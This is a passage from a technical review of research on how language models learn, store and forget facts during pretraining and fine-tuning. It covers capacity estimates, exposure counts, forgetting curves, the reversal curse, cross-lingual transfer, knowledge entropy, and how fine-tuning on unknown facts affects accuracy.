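The network's design affected how much it stored only when exposures were scarce. After 1,000 exposures, models without any feed-forward layers stored as much as ordinary ones, which confirms that attention layers can hold facts too. After 100 exposures, removing the feed-forward layers cut the stored knowledge by a factor of more than 1.5. Feed-forward layers may therefore matter mainly because they store facts after fewer exposures than attention layers do.

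Other text in the training data made a much larger difference. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part of useful biographies with seven parts of "junk" text. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models stored 20 times less of the useful knowledge than without the junk. Even with 1,000 exposures, they stored 1.3 times less than models given 100 exposures in clean data. When every useful text began with a special token, the models stored only 2 times less at 100 exposures. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to starting each Wikipedia paragraph with the site's address, which would let a model learn on its own that the source is rich in facts.

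Estimates of the upper limit also differ. In *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues estimate about 3.6 bits per weight for similar models. They counted all the information a model holds about its training data, except what it could have learned as a general pattern. This covers more than answers to questions, so both figures can be right. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines them into a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight.

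Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion weights could store more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024, as cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, that memorising every fact in the database Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion weights and 100 passes through the data. The two estimates cover different collections of facts. Allen-Zhu and Li also assume conditions that web text does not meet, since most of its facts appear far fewer than 1,000 times and are mixed with a great deal of other material.

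### Invented facts in web text

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, tested how a model's accuracy on a fact depends on the number of exposures during pretraining. They invented 2,048 facts (for example, that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles) and wrote varied documents about each one. They pretrained models from scratch on ordinary web text, mixing in these documents at different rates, and tested them with multiple-choice questions that never appeared in training.

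Accuracy was around chance with no exposures and rose roughly as the logarithm of the number of exposures. On such a curve, going from 10 to 100 exposures improves accuracy about as much as going from 100 to 1,000, so each additional exposure adds less than the one before.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the constant gains in OLMo, because the two experiments measure different things. Chang and colleagues followed the log-probability of individual phrases over ten exposures, whereas Gaber and colleagues averaged right and wrong answers over many facts. If some facts start out more likely than others, the model gets the easy ones right early and the hard ones much later. The average can then flatten out even while the log-probability of every fact still rises at the same rate.

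The gradual curve also looks different from the abrupt thresholds that Gu and colleagues found when they mixed biographies with web text. The type of question may explain part of the difference. To answer a multiple-choice question, the model only has to give the right answer a higher probability than a few others. A small rise in probability can be enough for that, long before the model would produce the answer without seeing the options.

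### Frequency and recall in natural text

Language models are most often wrong about facts that appear rarely in their training text. Kandpal and colleagues studied this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), where the "long tail" is the huge number of facts that each appear only a few times. Later work has tracked how the relationship between a fact's frequency and the model's accuracy develops during training.

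*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested checkpoints of OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. The paper estimated how often each fact appeared in the training data by counting the documents that contained both the subject and the answer. The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of a correct answer was 0.95 after about 125 billion tokens of training and 0.93 after about 1.7 trillion. By about 209 billion tokens, the model answered some 80% of the English questions correctly, and it improved little after that.

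The correlation of 0.93 is between frequency and the share of facts recalled, which averages out the differences between individual facts. It therefore doesn't show how well the count predicts whether the model knows a particular fact. Liu and colleagues also tried to predict the result for each fact separately, assuming that the model knows a fact if its count reaches a threshold. For each language, they chose the threshold that gave the most correct predictions.

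In English, the best threshold was 108 documents, and the rule correctly predicted whether the model would answer correctly for 82% of the facts. Always predicting success would have been nearly as accurate, since the model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly. Only 7 of the rule's errors were facts below the threshold that the model got right. The other 200 or so were facts above the threshold that it got wrong.

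The best thresholds in other languages ranged from 12 documents for Spanish to 3,485 for Arabic. In Spanish, the model can often use what it learned from English text, especially when names have the same spelling, and the document count cannot separate the two languages for such facts. The rule based on the Spanish threshold was also right only 60% of the time. The thresholds therefore don't show that the model needs 290 times as many exposures in Arabic.

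### Why no single number fits

Counting the documents that contain both the subject and the answer usually overstates the number of true exposures to a fact, especially for famous subjects and frequently mentioned places. A document can contain both without stating the fact. For example, a page about a street in Warsaw named after Marie Curie mentions both her and the city, but it may not say where she was born. This is more likely in long documents. Training also splits text into chunks, so the model may process the name and the answer in separate chunks and never connect them.

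Counts also miss some exposures, such as repeated statements of a fact within one document, but this only partly offsets the overcounting. Gaber and colleagues used invented facts because it is often impossible to trace how many times a model was trained on a real one.

Experiments with known exposure counts avoid this problem, but their results differ for other reasons. The table below compares some of them. The figure of 16 for Zucchet and colleagues is the average number of biographies per person, since training ran for 16,000 steps with 128 biographies each and covered 128,000 people.

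| Study | Training text | Exposures per fact | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zucchet and colleagues | Biographies only | 16 on average | 94.9% accuracy with the best schedule |
| *Physics of Language Models* | Biographies only | 100 | About 1 bit stored per weight |
| *Physics of Language Models* | Biographies only | 1,000 | About 2 bits stored per weight |
| Gu and colleagues | One part biographies, four parts web text | About 3,000 | Accuracy close to zero in a small model |
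| Liu and colleagues | Natural text, tested in English | 108 documents with subject and answer | Best threshold, right for 82% of facts |

Much of the disagreement over how many exposures a fact needs comes from competition with web text, which can keep a small model from storing the biographies at all. The interval between exposures also matters, because gains can't accumulate if each one fades completely before the next exposure. A number of exposures therefore means little unless it is reported with the model's size, the rest of its training data and the test used to decide when it has learned the fact.

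### Memorised but not answerable

The model trained on one fixed biography per person answered only 9.7% of questions correctly, but the capacity measurements show that a lack of stored information was not the cause. After 1,000 exposures, models trained on fixed texts stored almost as many bits per weight as those trained on varied texts. Yet Allen-Zhu and Li report that questions can extract close to 0% of the knowledge from the fixed-text models.

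The order of the sentences may explain this. A biography might give the name, birth date and birth city before the university, and by then call the person only "she". At that point, the date and city identify the person as well as the name does. If every exposure repeats the same text, the model can use the whole preceding passage as the key for the university. A question such as "Which university did Anya Forger attend?" provides only the name, so the lookup fails.

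Varied texts make this shortcut unreliable. If the wording changes and the university sometimes comes first and sometimes last among the details, only the name always precedes it. The model then predicts the university best by linking it to the name, which is also the link it needs to answer a question about the person.

Training on rewritten text does not require a larger model. Allen-Zhu and Li had another language model rewrite each biography 40 times and trained on each version 25 times, for 1,000 exposures. Capacity remained close to 2 bits per weight. Repeating a single text 1,000 times was slightly worse than using different wordings, because the model used some of its capacity to memorise sentence structure.

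Questions in the training data can also help a model use what it has memorised. According to the summary of the earlier biography work in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026), including questions and answers about some facts during pretraining made other facts easier to recall. Adding the questions only during fine-tuning did not have this effect.

### Facts in reverse

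A model that has learned "A is B" may be unable to produce A when given B, a failure often called the reversal curse. For example, a model trained on the sentence "The mayor of Lindvik is Anna Berg" may correctly name the mayor of Lindvik but fail to name the town Anna Berg governs.

Next-token training makes this unsurprising. The sentence trains the model to predict "Anna Berg" after "Lindvik", and at no point does it have to predict "Lindvik" after "Anna Berg". The associative memory shows the same asymmetry. If k is the key for Lindvik and u is the vector for Anna Berg, the stored pair is the matrix W = ukᵀ. With vectors of length 1, looking up the town gives

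Wk = u(k·k) = u

Looking up the mayor instead gives

Wu = u(k·u)

When k and u are at right angles, multiplying the matrix ukᵀ by u gives zero. The matrix still contains the association, because multiplying its transpose, kuᵀ, by u would return k. But a network applies its weights in only one direction, so it has to store the reverse association separately. This argument is simplified, since a real model could in principle learn a general procedure for reversing facts.

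Rewriting the training text also helps models recall facts in reverse, according to work that *Physics of Language Models* cites. Some rewritten sentences will put the person before the town, as in "Anna Berg is the mayor of Lindvik". That sentence exposes the model to the fact in the other direction, so this improvement does not show that the model has learned to reverse facts by itself. Famous facts appear in both orders in ordinary text, so the failure would be easiest to see with rare facts.

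### Facts in another language

A translation expresses the same fact in completely different words. Gaber and colleagues measured how much an exposure in one language helps a model answer in another. They pretrained models on two languages and gave different groups of facts 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in each. They then fitted the equation

accuracy in A = α + β_A × (exposures in A) + β_B × (exposures in B)

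The ratio β_B/β_A is the value of a foreign exposure relative to a native one. Averaged over both directions, it was 0.9% for English and Arabic in a model with 360 million weights. At that rate, the model would need about 110 exposures in one language to get the benefit of one exposure in the other. For English and Russian, the ratio was 1.9%, and a model with 7 billion weights reached 5.9% in a larger-scale test. These percentages are approximate because the equation is a straight-line fit to a curve that flattens out.

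Facts can fail to transfer between languages even when grammar and culture are identical, as an experiment with two copies of English shows. The researchers gave the second copy its own set of tokens, so the word "city" in one copy shared no tokens with "city" in the other. The value of an exposure in the other copy was −2.6%, which is effectively zero. When the researchers forced matching tokens to share half of their vectors, the value rose to 82.7%.

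So these models' knowledge of a fact was largely tied to the tokens in which they had read it. This also helps to explain the results from natural text. Liu and colleagues found that knowledge from English carried over most widely to languages in the Latin script, which share many names and word fragments with English. In other languages, the rare facts that the model knew mostly had few possible answers, such as which continent a country is in, so some of its correct answers may be good guesses.

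### When paraphrasing helps

Varying a fact's wording seems to help enormously in Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments but only modestly in Chang and colleagues' experiments with OLMo. Lee and colleagues think batch size explains the difference. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 short sequences, while Chang and colleagues used batches of 2,048 longer ones.

Lee and colleagues continued the pretraining of OLMo-2 models on new documents with different batch sizes. In batches of 64 sequences, repeating the original text helped the 7-billion-weight model for about 20 exposures. After that, the model overfitted and its scores on questions requiring inference fell sharply. With nine paraphrases in rotation, it kept improving until about the 40th exposure. In batches of 256, the original text alone did almost as well as the paraphrases on these questions. A larger batch contains more general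 text, which appears to prevent overfitting as paraphrases do. Paraphrasing slightly hurt the 1-billion-weight model.

This could plausibly explain part of the disagreement, but probably not the whole gap between 9.7% and 96%, because the two earlier studies also differed in their training text, tests and number of exposures. A model whose general training already includes many ways of phrasing things may also depend less on paraphrases of each new fact.

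### Auxiliary views

Important knowledge usually reaches a model in more than one form. For example, tutorials, blog posts and forum questions explain the content of a well-known scientific paper in new contexts. Lee and colleagues call these texts auxiliary views and distinguish them from paraphrases, which keep the structure of the original and change only its wording.

In one study, researchers collected 36 documents absent from OLMo-2's training data: 12 computer science papers, 12 American court opinions and 12 medical case reports. One language model wrote paraphrases of each document, and a second model wrote textbook chapters, blog posts and answers to imagined questions. The researchers then continued pretraining OLMo-2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, inserting this material into 100 consecutive batches of general text.

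Every model trains on the same number of tokens about the documents, so a model that also trains on auxiliary views gets fewer exposures to the original. One set of tests covers facts stated in a sentence of the original, and each answer is a phrase from that sentence. The other covers conclusions that follow from the text but are not stated in it.

In one experiment, Lee and colleagues resumed pretraining the 7-billion-parameter model with its original data, learning rate schedule and optimiser state. The results after 100 steps are below, where log-probabilities closer to zero are better.

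| Text about the documents | Facts: log-probability | Facts: multiple choice | Inference: log-probability | Inference: multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | −16.30 | 34.3% | −14.79 | 41.3% |
| Originals | −10.00 | 37.2% | −12.85 | 42.1% |
| Originals and paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% | −12.53 | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | −9.56 | 40.3% | −10.82 | 49.2% |
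| Auxiliary views only | −11.99 | 42.3% | −10.62 | 50.9% |

Explanations predictably help with inference. The improvement on stated facts is more surprising, because the auxiliary views contain only 33% of the answer phrases, compared with 70% in the originals. The originals don't contain every phrase because the question writers could adjust the wording to fit. Fewer exposures to the exact answer led to better scores, so the benefit cannot come from the new texts repeating the answers more often.

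The model trained only on auxiliary views had the best multiple-choice scores but the worst log-probability on facts of any trained model. The choice between auxiliary views alone and a mixture therefore depends on whether the aim is for the model to recognize the right answer or to produce the original phrase.

The gains are real but fairly small. Adding auxiliary views raised the factual multiple-choice score by 2.8 percentage points and the inference score by 7.5 points, or about 24 of 322 questions. All the questions come from the same 36 documents, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would. The pattern held for most measures in five other models, including ones from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Among the OLMo-2 models, the benefit was negligible at 1 billion weights and grew with size.

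The capable model that wrote the auxiliary views might have passed on its own knowledge. Lee and colleagues had eleven generator configurations write new versions. Factual scores were all between 38.5% and 40.5%, compared with 37.7% for paraphrases, and showed no relation to how much the generators knew about the subjects. Scores tended to be higher when a generator had written more text (r = 0.68).

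Lee and colleagues conclude that a broader conceptual understanding makes individual facts easier to memorise. The correlation with the amount of text supports a simpler possibility, that models benefit from more distinct sentences. But paraphrases were also distinct and helped much less, so varied wording alone does not seem sufficient. New contexts may work because they connect a fact to more of the cues that a later question could contain. An experiment could test this by varying the number of contexts while holding the number of distinct sentences constant.

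## How facts are forgotten as pretraining goes on

Training keeps changing the weights that store a fact long after the model has learned it. Most of the later training text is unrelated to the fact, and each update can disturb what was stored a little. Whether the model retains the fact depends on how fast the gain from each exposure fades and how soon the next exposure comes.

### The retained fraction

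Chang and colleagues measured this fading with the invented passages they had inserted into OLMo's training data. After the tenth and last exposure, they trained the model on ordinary text for about 1,500 more steps and tracked how much of its total gain was left. Their measure is a retained fraction:

R(t) = [ln p(t steps after the last peak) − ln p(start)] / [ln p(last peak) − ln p(start)]

Here p is the probability of the target phrase, "start" is the moment before the first exposure, and the last peak is the highest value in the 50 steps after the final exposure. R is 1 at the peak and 0 when the model has lost everything it gained. If the model barely learned a passage, the denominator is close to zero and R can be very large, so the researchers removed outliers before averaging.

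When they plotted the average R against the logarithm of t, the points fell close to a straight line:

R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a × log(t₂/t₁)

The decay constant a measures how fast the model forgets. For the 7-billion-weight model halfway through the study's range (500 billion tokens), a was 0.25 when the passages were identical copies and 0.21 when they were paraphrased. In both cases, the test repeated the exact text.

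The paper does not state the base of the logarithm, but its appendix shows that it is 10. The line for identical copies reaches zero at a listed "log(Tokens)" value of 11.02. In base 10 that is about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 training steps of 4.2 million tokens each. With natural logarithms it would be about 61,000 tokens, less than 2% of one batch.

The model loses another 25% of its peak gain with each tenfold increase in the time since the peak. According to the fitted line, 60% of the gain is left after 100 steps and 35% after 1,000. Suppose the exposures raised the log probability of a right answer by 4 nats, which takes the probability from 0.2% to 10.9%. After 100 steps, 2.4 nats remain and the probability is 2.2%. After 1,000 steps, 1.4 nats remain and it is 0.8%. The model loses one nat in those 900 steps and would lose the next over another 9,000.

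Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but they fitted R as a linear function of log time. In a power law, R would be proportional to t^(−b), which is a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic. The two curves can look similar over a short range but diverge over a longer one. A power law that matches the fitted line at 100 and 1,000 steps would still leave about 16% of the gain at step 25,000, where the fitted line reaches zero.

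### Duplicates, learning rate and batch size

The decay constants below are for the same middle checkpoint. Larger values mean faster forgetting. OLMo normally uses batches of 2,048 sequences, and the researchers repeated the experiment with batches of 128.

| Test | Identical copies, batch 2,048 | Paraphrases, batch 2,048 | Identical copies, batch 128 | Paraphrases, batch 128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
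| Exact text | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Paraphrased sentence | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Combined information | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Knowledge that combines several sentences grows the least with each exposure, but it also fades the most slowly. This held in nearly all the runs with normal batches. The exception was the latest checkpoint trained on paraphrases, where the decay constant was 0.19 for combined knowledge and 0.18 for exact text.

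Developers routinely remove duplicate documents from training data because it improves their models. Chang and colleagues suggest that slower forgetting is part of the reason, but their evidence is moderate. Paraphrases slowed the forgetting of exact text at all three checkpoints, but for paraphrased sentences the benefit was small at the middle checkpoint and absent at the latest one (0.21 in both cases). With small batches, paraphrases had no advantage.

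The number of exposures may explain why that last result seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that paraphrases help most in small batches. Each passage appeared only ten times here, and the overfitting they saw set in after about 20 exposures.

Forgetting also appeared to slow down late in pretraining. For identical copies and exact text, the decay constant fell from 0.25 at the middle checkpoint to 0.20 at the latest one. The learning rate had dropped by more than half between those checkpoints, so each update changed the weights less. To separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the training stage, the researchers trained three checkpoints at the same constant learning rate, using batches of 128. The decay constants were then 0.29, 0.30 and 0.35, from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The slower forgetting therefore came from the smaller updates, not from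 better retention by the later checkpoint.

Cutting the batch size increased the immediate gain from an exposure but generally made it fade faster. For identical copies and exact text, the estimated point of complete loss fell from about 25,000 training steps to 11,000. In tokens, it fell from 105 billion to 2.8 billion, a factor of 37, mostly because each small batch contains 16 times fewer tokens. Tokens are still the right unit for natural text, because a fact's frequency determines how many tokens separate its exposures, whatever the batch size.

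The researchers reset the optimiser before the small-batch runs, which could have disturbed the model. This probably had little effect on the rate of forgetting, since the runs at a constant learning rate kept the optimiser's state and gave nearly the same constants at the middle checkpoint. The researchers also left the learning rate unchanged, which is a more serious concern. Practitioners usually lower it for smaller batches, and doing so might have slowed the forgetting. The experiment tested only two batch sizes, so it doesn't show how the effect changes between them.

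### When exposures come too far apart

If the gain from one exposure to a fact disappears before the next, the exposures can't build on each other. The fitted line gives an estimate of how long the gain lasts. At 1,000 steps after the peak, 35% of the gain is left, and each tenfold increase in time removes 25 percentage points. The gain therefore reaches zero after another 0.35/0.25 = 1.4 tenfold increases, which is 1,000 × 10^1.4 ≈ 25,000 steps after the peak.

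If a fact appears every 30,000 steps, the model would then have to learn it from scratch each time. Chang and colleagues use the term "learnability threshold" for the longest interval at which a model can still learn a fact. They argue that a model will never learn to produce a fact with a longer interval, however long training continues. This would help explain why models do poorly on rare facts. Larger and more varied datasets would also have a specific benefit if they bring more facts under the threshold.

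An interval just under the threshold would not be enough, though. Suppose the gain from each exposure fades separately along the fitted line. At any moment, only exposures from the last 25,000 steps still count, so the total gain levels off. Adding up what remains of each one gives these limits:

- With an exposure every 100 steps, the total levels off at about 28 times the gain from a single exposure.
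- With one every 1,000 steps, it levels off at about 3.4 times.
- With one every 10,000 steps, it levels off at about 1.1 times.

If one exposure adds 0.5 nats, these limits are 14, 1.7 and 0.6 nats. An answer that starts at a probability of 0.2% needs about 5 nats to overtake the most likely answer at 30%, so only the first schedule would succeed. The calculation is rough because it applies a curve measured after ten exposures to each exposure separately. But it suggests that how often a fact must appear depends on how unlikely the answer was at the start, as well as on the rate of forgetting.

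A fact that appears once every 105 billion tokens, the threshold interval, appears about 14 times in 1.5 trillion tokens of training. In the multilingual tests of OLMo-7B, a cutoff of 108 documents best separated known from unknown English facts. The two figures are compatible if 14 exposures are only just enough for gains to overlap and a correct answer requires many more. Document counts also overstate true exposures, which could explain part of the gap.

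All of this is extrapolated from injected facts. Chang and colleagues tracked forgetting for about 1,500 steps, and the estimated threshold is about 17 times further out. They did not observe a model failing to accumulate rare facts from natural text. The estimate also depends on the shape of the forgetting curve, because under a power law some of the gain always remains and there is no sharp threshold.

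Even if the straight line holds, a small error in its slope would change the threshold substantially. With the same 35% left at step 1,000, a decay constant of 0.22 instead of 0.25 would move the threshold from 25,000 steps to 39,000. The researchers caution that the real threshold may differ from their estimate. It probably varies between facts, depending on how many related facts the training data contain and whether the answer changes over time.

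### Facts learned and forgotten in Wikipedia

In their LMEnt study of models trained on Wikipedia, Gottesman and colleagues measured what share of real facts the 1-billion-weight model learned and forgot in each interval of 20,000 steps. They grouped the facts by how many text chunks in the interval contained both the subject and the answer.

The shares of facts learned and forgotten both rose with frequency. Over all the intervals combined, the model forgot 5.2% of the facts in the most frequent group, which appeared in more than 1,000 chunks per interval, and learned 8% of the facts that appeared in only 1 to 10.

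It is surprising that models forget frequent facts if facts fade only because exposures stop. More than 1,000 chunks in 20,000 steps is an average of at least one every 20 steps, far too often for the gain to disappear in between. One reason the figure is high is that a model can only forget what it knows. LMEnt models answered up to 66% of the questions about frequent pairs correctly but only 7.4% of all questions, so a much larger share of the frequent facts could be forgotten.

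For some of the forgotten facts, the right answer may also have been only slightly more probable than a wrong one, so a small change in the weights could reverse their order. Another experiment in the same study gives this idea some support. Gottesman and colleagues looked for facts whose answers had switched between right and wrong across six checkpoints. They then put a false version of each fact in the prompt, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and asked the model to complete the original sentence. The model repeated the false answer more often for facts that had switched more often during training. Such facts seem to be weakly held, and a model that gets one wrong after getting it right may still retain some trace of it.

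The success with rare facts also has more than one possible explanation. The count covers a single interval, so the fact may have appeared earlier in training. Some answers are easy to guess. A model that has learned which country a person comes from can often predict their religion without having learned it as a separate fact.

The model learned many facts in the first 20,000 steps, but it learned the largest share in the last 20,000, when the learning rate was lowest. The pattern differed between relations. The model learned the most facts about countries between steps 80,000 and 100,000, and the most about religion between steps 60,000 and 80,000.

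Gottesman and colleagues conclude that learning did not follow the learning rate. The OLMo results suggest that a low rate could help because smaller updates damage existing knowledge less. Facts that had been switching between right and wrong answers may then settle on the right one. This is still a guess, because the study did not vary the learning rate.

### Knowledge entropy

A model might also become less able to take in new facts as pretraining continues. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, looked for a cause in the feed-forward layers. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum of value vectors:

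output = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₘvₘ

The coefficients c depend on the input, and the vectors v are part of the model's weights. Knowledge entropy measures how evenly the layer uses its value vectors. Each vector's share q is the average absolute size of its coefficient over many tokens of text, divided by the sum of these averages for all the vectors in the layer. The entropy of the layer is −Σ q ln q, and the model's knowledge entropy is the sum of these entropies over all layers.

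For a layer with four value vectors used equally, the entropy is ln 4 = 1.39. If one vector has a 70% share and the others have 10% each, the entropy is 0.94. Because usage is averaged over tokens before the entropy is computed, a low value means the same vectors dominate across the whole text. A layer that used only a few vectors for each token, but different ones each time, would still have high entropy.

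In OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights, knowledge entropy fell steadily throughout pretraining. It fell in every layer, most of all in the last.

This could affect learning because each value vector vᵢ is multiplied by its coefficient cᵢ in the output, so the error signal that updates vᵢ is also multiplied by cᵢ. Vectors with large coefficients therefore change the most. If the same few vectors always have the largest coefficients, training keeps writing new facts over the weights the model uses for old ones.

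To test this, Kim and colleagues took OLMo checkpoints from different stages of pretraining and trained each one on 205,000 instances from PubMed, a collection of biomedical abstracts. They mixed in invented passages from Chang and colleagues' dataset, repeating each one ten times. They measured learning as the relative improvement in log-probability on questions about the passages, and forgetting as the relative decline on six general benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly test science and common sense, so "forgetting" here refers more to broad abilities than to individual facts.

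Later checkpoints learned less about the passages, and their benchmark scores fell more. Across checkpoints, knowledge entropy had a correlation of 0.94 with learning and −0.96 with forgetting. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because anything that changes steadily during pretraining, such as the number of tokens read, would also correlate strongly with a steady decline in learning.

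An intervention provides better evidence. In the final checkpoint, the researchers found the least active half of the value vectors in each layer and scaled up the weights that produce their coefficients. Raising these coefficients to the layer's average or above generally improved both learning and retention, while setting them to half the average made both worse. So the spread of activity seems to matter, at least in the final checkpoint.

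But the modified model still did worse than an earlier checkpoint with similar knowledge entropy, and applying the same change to earlier checkpoints tended to hurt their performance. Low entropy is probably only part of what changes in an older model. Kim and colleagues recommend starting from a checkpoint about halfway through the learning rate schedule when adding knowledge by further training. These checkpoints had the best overall results after the further training, because earlier ones started out weaker and later ones learned less and forgot more.

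### Does the ability to learn decline?

The evidence on whether models get worse at learning new facts as pretraining goes on seems contradictory. Kim and colleagues found that later checkpoints learn less. Chang and colleagues found that the immediate gain from an exposure to a fact stays about the same, and Zucchet and colleagues found that facts about new people become easier to learn.

The two OLMo studies differ most clearly in what they measured. Chang and colleagues measured the rise within 50 steps of each exposure, while Kim and colleagues measured what was left at the end of a training run of about 1,600 steps, which depends on forgetting as well as learning. A model could gain as much as before from each exposure and still end up with less if the gains faded faster.

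The learning rate could also have contributed. When Chang and colleagues resumed training at 1.5 trillion tokens, the schedule had lowered the larger model's learning rate to about 0.0001. In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues trained every checkpoint at 0.0004, a fourfold increase for a late checkpoint but less than a 1.5-fold increase for one at 170 billion tokens. The larger increase might disturb the late model's weights more. But the learning rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern at other rates, including 0.0001. They also saw it with general web text in place of PubMed, so the unfamiliar subject matter can't fully explain it either.

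The biography experiments concern an earlier stage of learning. Zucchet and colleagues argue that the model improves from one group of people to the next because its attention patterns get better, and attention patching supports this explanation. The OLMo checkpoints that Chang and colleagues tested were probably past this stage.

More practice at switching groups did not always help. When the group changed many times early in training, at a high learning rate, the model later became worse at learning new groups.

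The biography results agree with Kim and colleagues' findings on forgetting. As training went on, the model lost more of the facts it had learned about earlier groups each time it moved to a new one, and it lost them much faster than it learned facts about the new people. The losses became mild only at very low learning rates. At those rates, the model sometimes recalled the second-to-last group better than the last, because its weights could no longer change enough for it to learn the last group well.

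Chang and colleagues' runs at a constant learning rate give a weaker hint in the same direction. Between the earliest and latest checkpoints, the decay constant for exact text rose from 0.29 to 0.35 with identical copies and from 0.29 to 0.33 with paraphrases. For conclusions that combine information, it fell from 0.28 to 0.25 with identical copies and from 0.30 to 0.22 with paraphrases. A model later in pretraining may therefore lose exact wording faster but keep these broader conclusions longer.

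## What happens when a model is fine-tuned on facts it does not know

The biography models in the last section lost facts about earlier people when they were trained on new people. Fine-tuning can cause a similar loss in ordinary language models, often by accident. The people who write fine-tuning questions rarely know which facts a model learned in pretraining, so some of their answers will contain facts it didn't learn.

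Several researchers, including John Schulman and Yoav Goldberg, suspected that training a model on answers its own knowledge doesn't support might teach it to give unsupported answers to other questions too. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They fine-tuned one model on many versions of a dataset that differed only in their share of unfamiliar facts, then measured how well each resulting model answered questions about other facts.

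### Sorting questions by what the model knows

The model was PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had only been pretrained. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset of Wikidata facts written as simple questions such as "Where was [name] born?" The researchers used 12 relations and dropped questions with more than one right answer. They also kept all subjects and answers in the training questions out of the test questions.

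To find out what the model knew before fine-tuning, the researchers put four solved examples of the same relation in front of each question. This 4-shot prompt shows the model what kind of answer to give. Because the choice of examples can change the answer, they asked each question with ten different sets.

For each of the ten prompts, the researchers collected one greedy answer, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and 16 sampled answers, in which it picks tokens at random but favours likely ones. That makes 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question, and more than 15 million answers for the whole dataset. They sorted the questions as follows.

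| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of test questions | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HighlyKnown | All right | Any result | 23.5% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Some right | Any result | 25.8% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | None right | At least one right | 17.7% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | None right | None right | 33.0% | Where is Benedict located? |

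The first three categories together make up the Known questions.

Every fine-tuning dataset had 6,142 examples and the same mix of relations, but the share of Unknown examples ranged from 0 to 100%. The researchers trained the model on each dataset for 50 epochs, or complete passes through the data, so each fact appeared 50 times in the same wording. By the end, the model answered every training question correctly. The researchers also recorded results at early stopping, the epoch with the best accuracy on a separate set of development questions, which usually came after 5 to 10 epochs.

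### Late damage from slowly learned facts

When half the fine-tuning examples were Unknown, the model had learned most of the Known examples by early stopping but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. As it learned the rest, its accuracy on the test questions fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

Gekhman and colleagues conclude that language models struggle to acquire new facts through fine-tuning, because the model learned Unknown examples more slowly than Known ones. This comparison exaggerates the difficulty, since the model could already answer many of the Known questions and mostly had to learn when to give those answers. It did learn every Unknown example within 50 exposures, at least when the questions were worded as in training. *From Style to Facts*, a large study of Gemini 1.5 models, also disputes that fine-tuning is inherently bad at teaching facts.

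A larger Unknown share led to lower test accuracy, however long the model trained. The Unknown examples might have been harmful themselves, or they might only have taken the place of useful Known examples, since the dataset size was fixed. To separate these explanations, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the Unknown examples from each dataset without replacing them and trained new models on the rest.

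Removing the Unknown examples made almost no difference at early stopping, so they had neither helped nor harmed the model by then. After 50 epochs, models trained on the full datasets did clearly worse than those trained only on the Known examples, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples. Models trained only on Known examples lost little accuracy between early stopping and epoch 50, so the length of training alone can't explain the damage. The conclusions held at learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower.

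### Putting a number on the damage

Gekhman and colleagues recorded test accuracy after every epoch for all their datasets and fitted a linear regression:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of Known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the whole dataset, and U is the same for Unknown examples. In a dataset that is half Unknown, neither can exceed 0.5.

If the model has learned all of the Known half of such a dataset and none of the Unknown half, its predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5 = 40.6%. Once it has also learned the Unknown half, the prediction falls by 8.3 × 0.5 = 4.2 points to 36.4%. Learning the Unknown half therefore lowers accuracy slightly more than learning the Known half raised it. The measured accuracies were 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% at the end. Both are 2.4 points above the predictions, but the predicted drop is almost exactly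 right.

The regression explains 86% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86), but this is weaker evidence than it seems because many of the data points are successive epochs of the same training run. The number of Unknown examples learned also rises steadily with training time, so the regression alone can't separate the effect of learning them from the effect of training longer. The experiment that deleted the Unknown examples is better evidence of the cause.

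The straight line also seems to underestimate the damage at the extreme. It predicts 28.6% accuracy for a model that has learned a dataset of only Unknown examples, but the measured accuracy was 25.8%.

### Training on one category at a time

In another experiment, the researchers trained on 6,142 examples from a single category and compared the results with those from a dataset with the natural mix of categories. The table gives test accuracy in percent, first at early stopping and then after 50 epochs.

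| Training examples | All test questions | HighlyKnown test questions | MaybeKnown test questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 |

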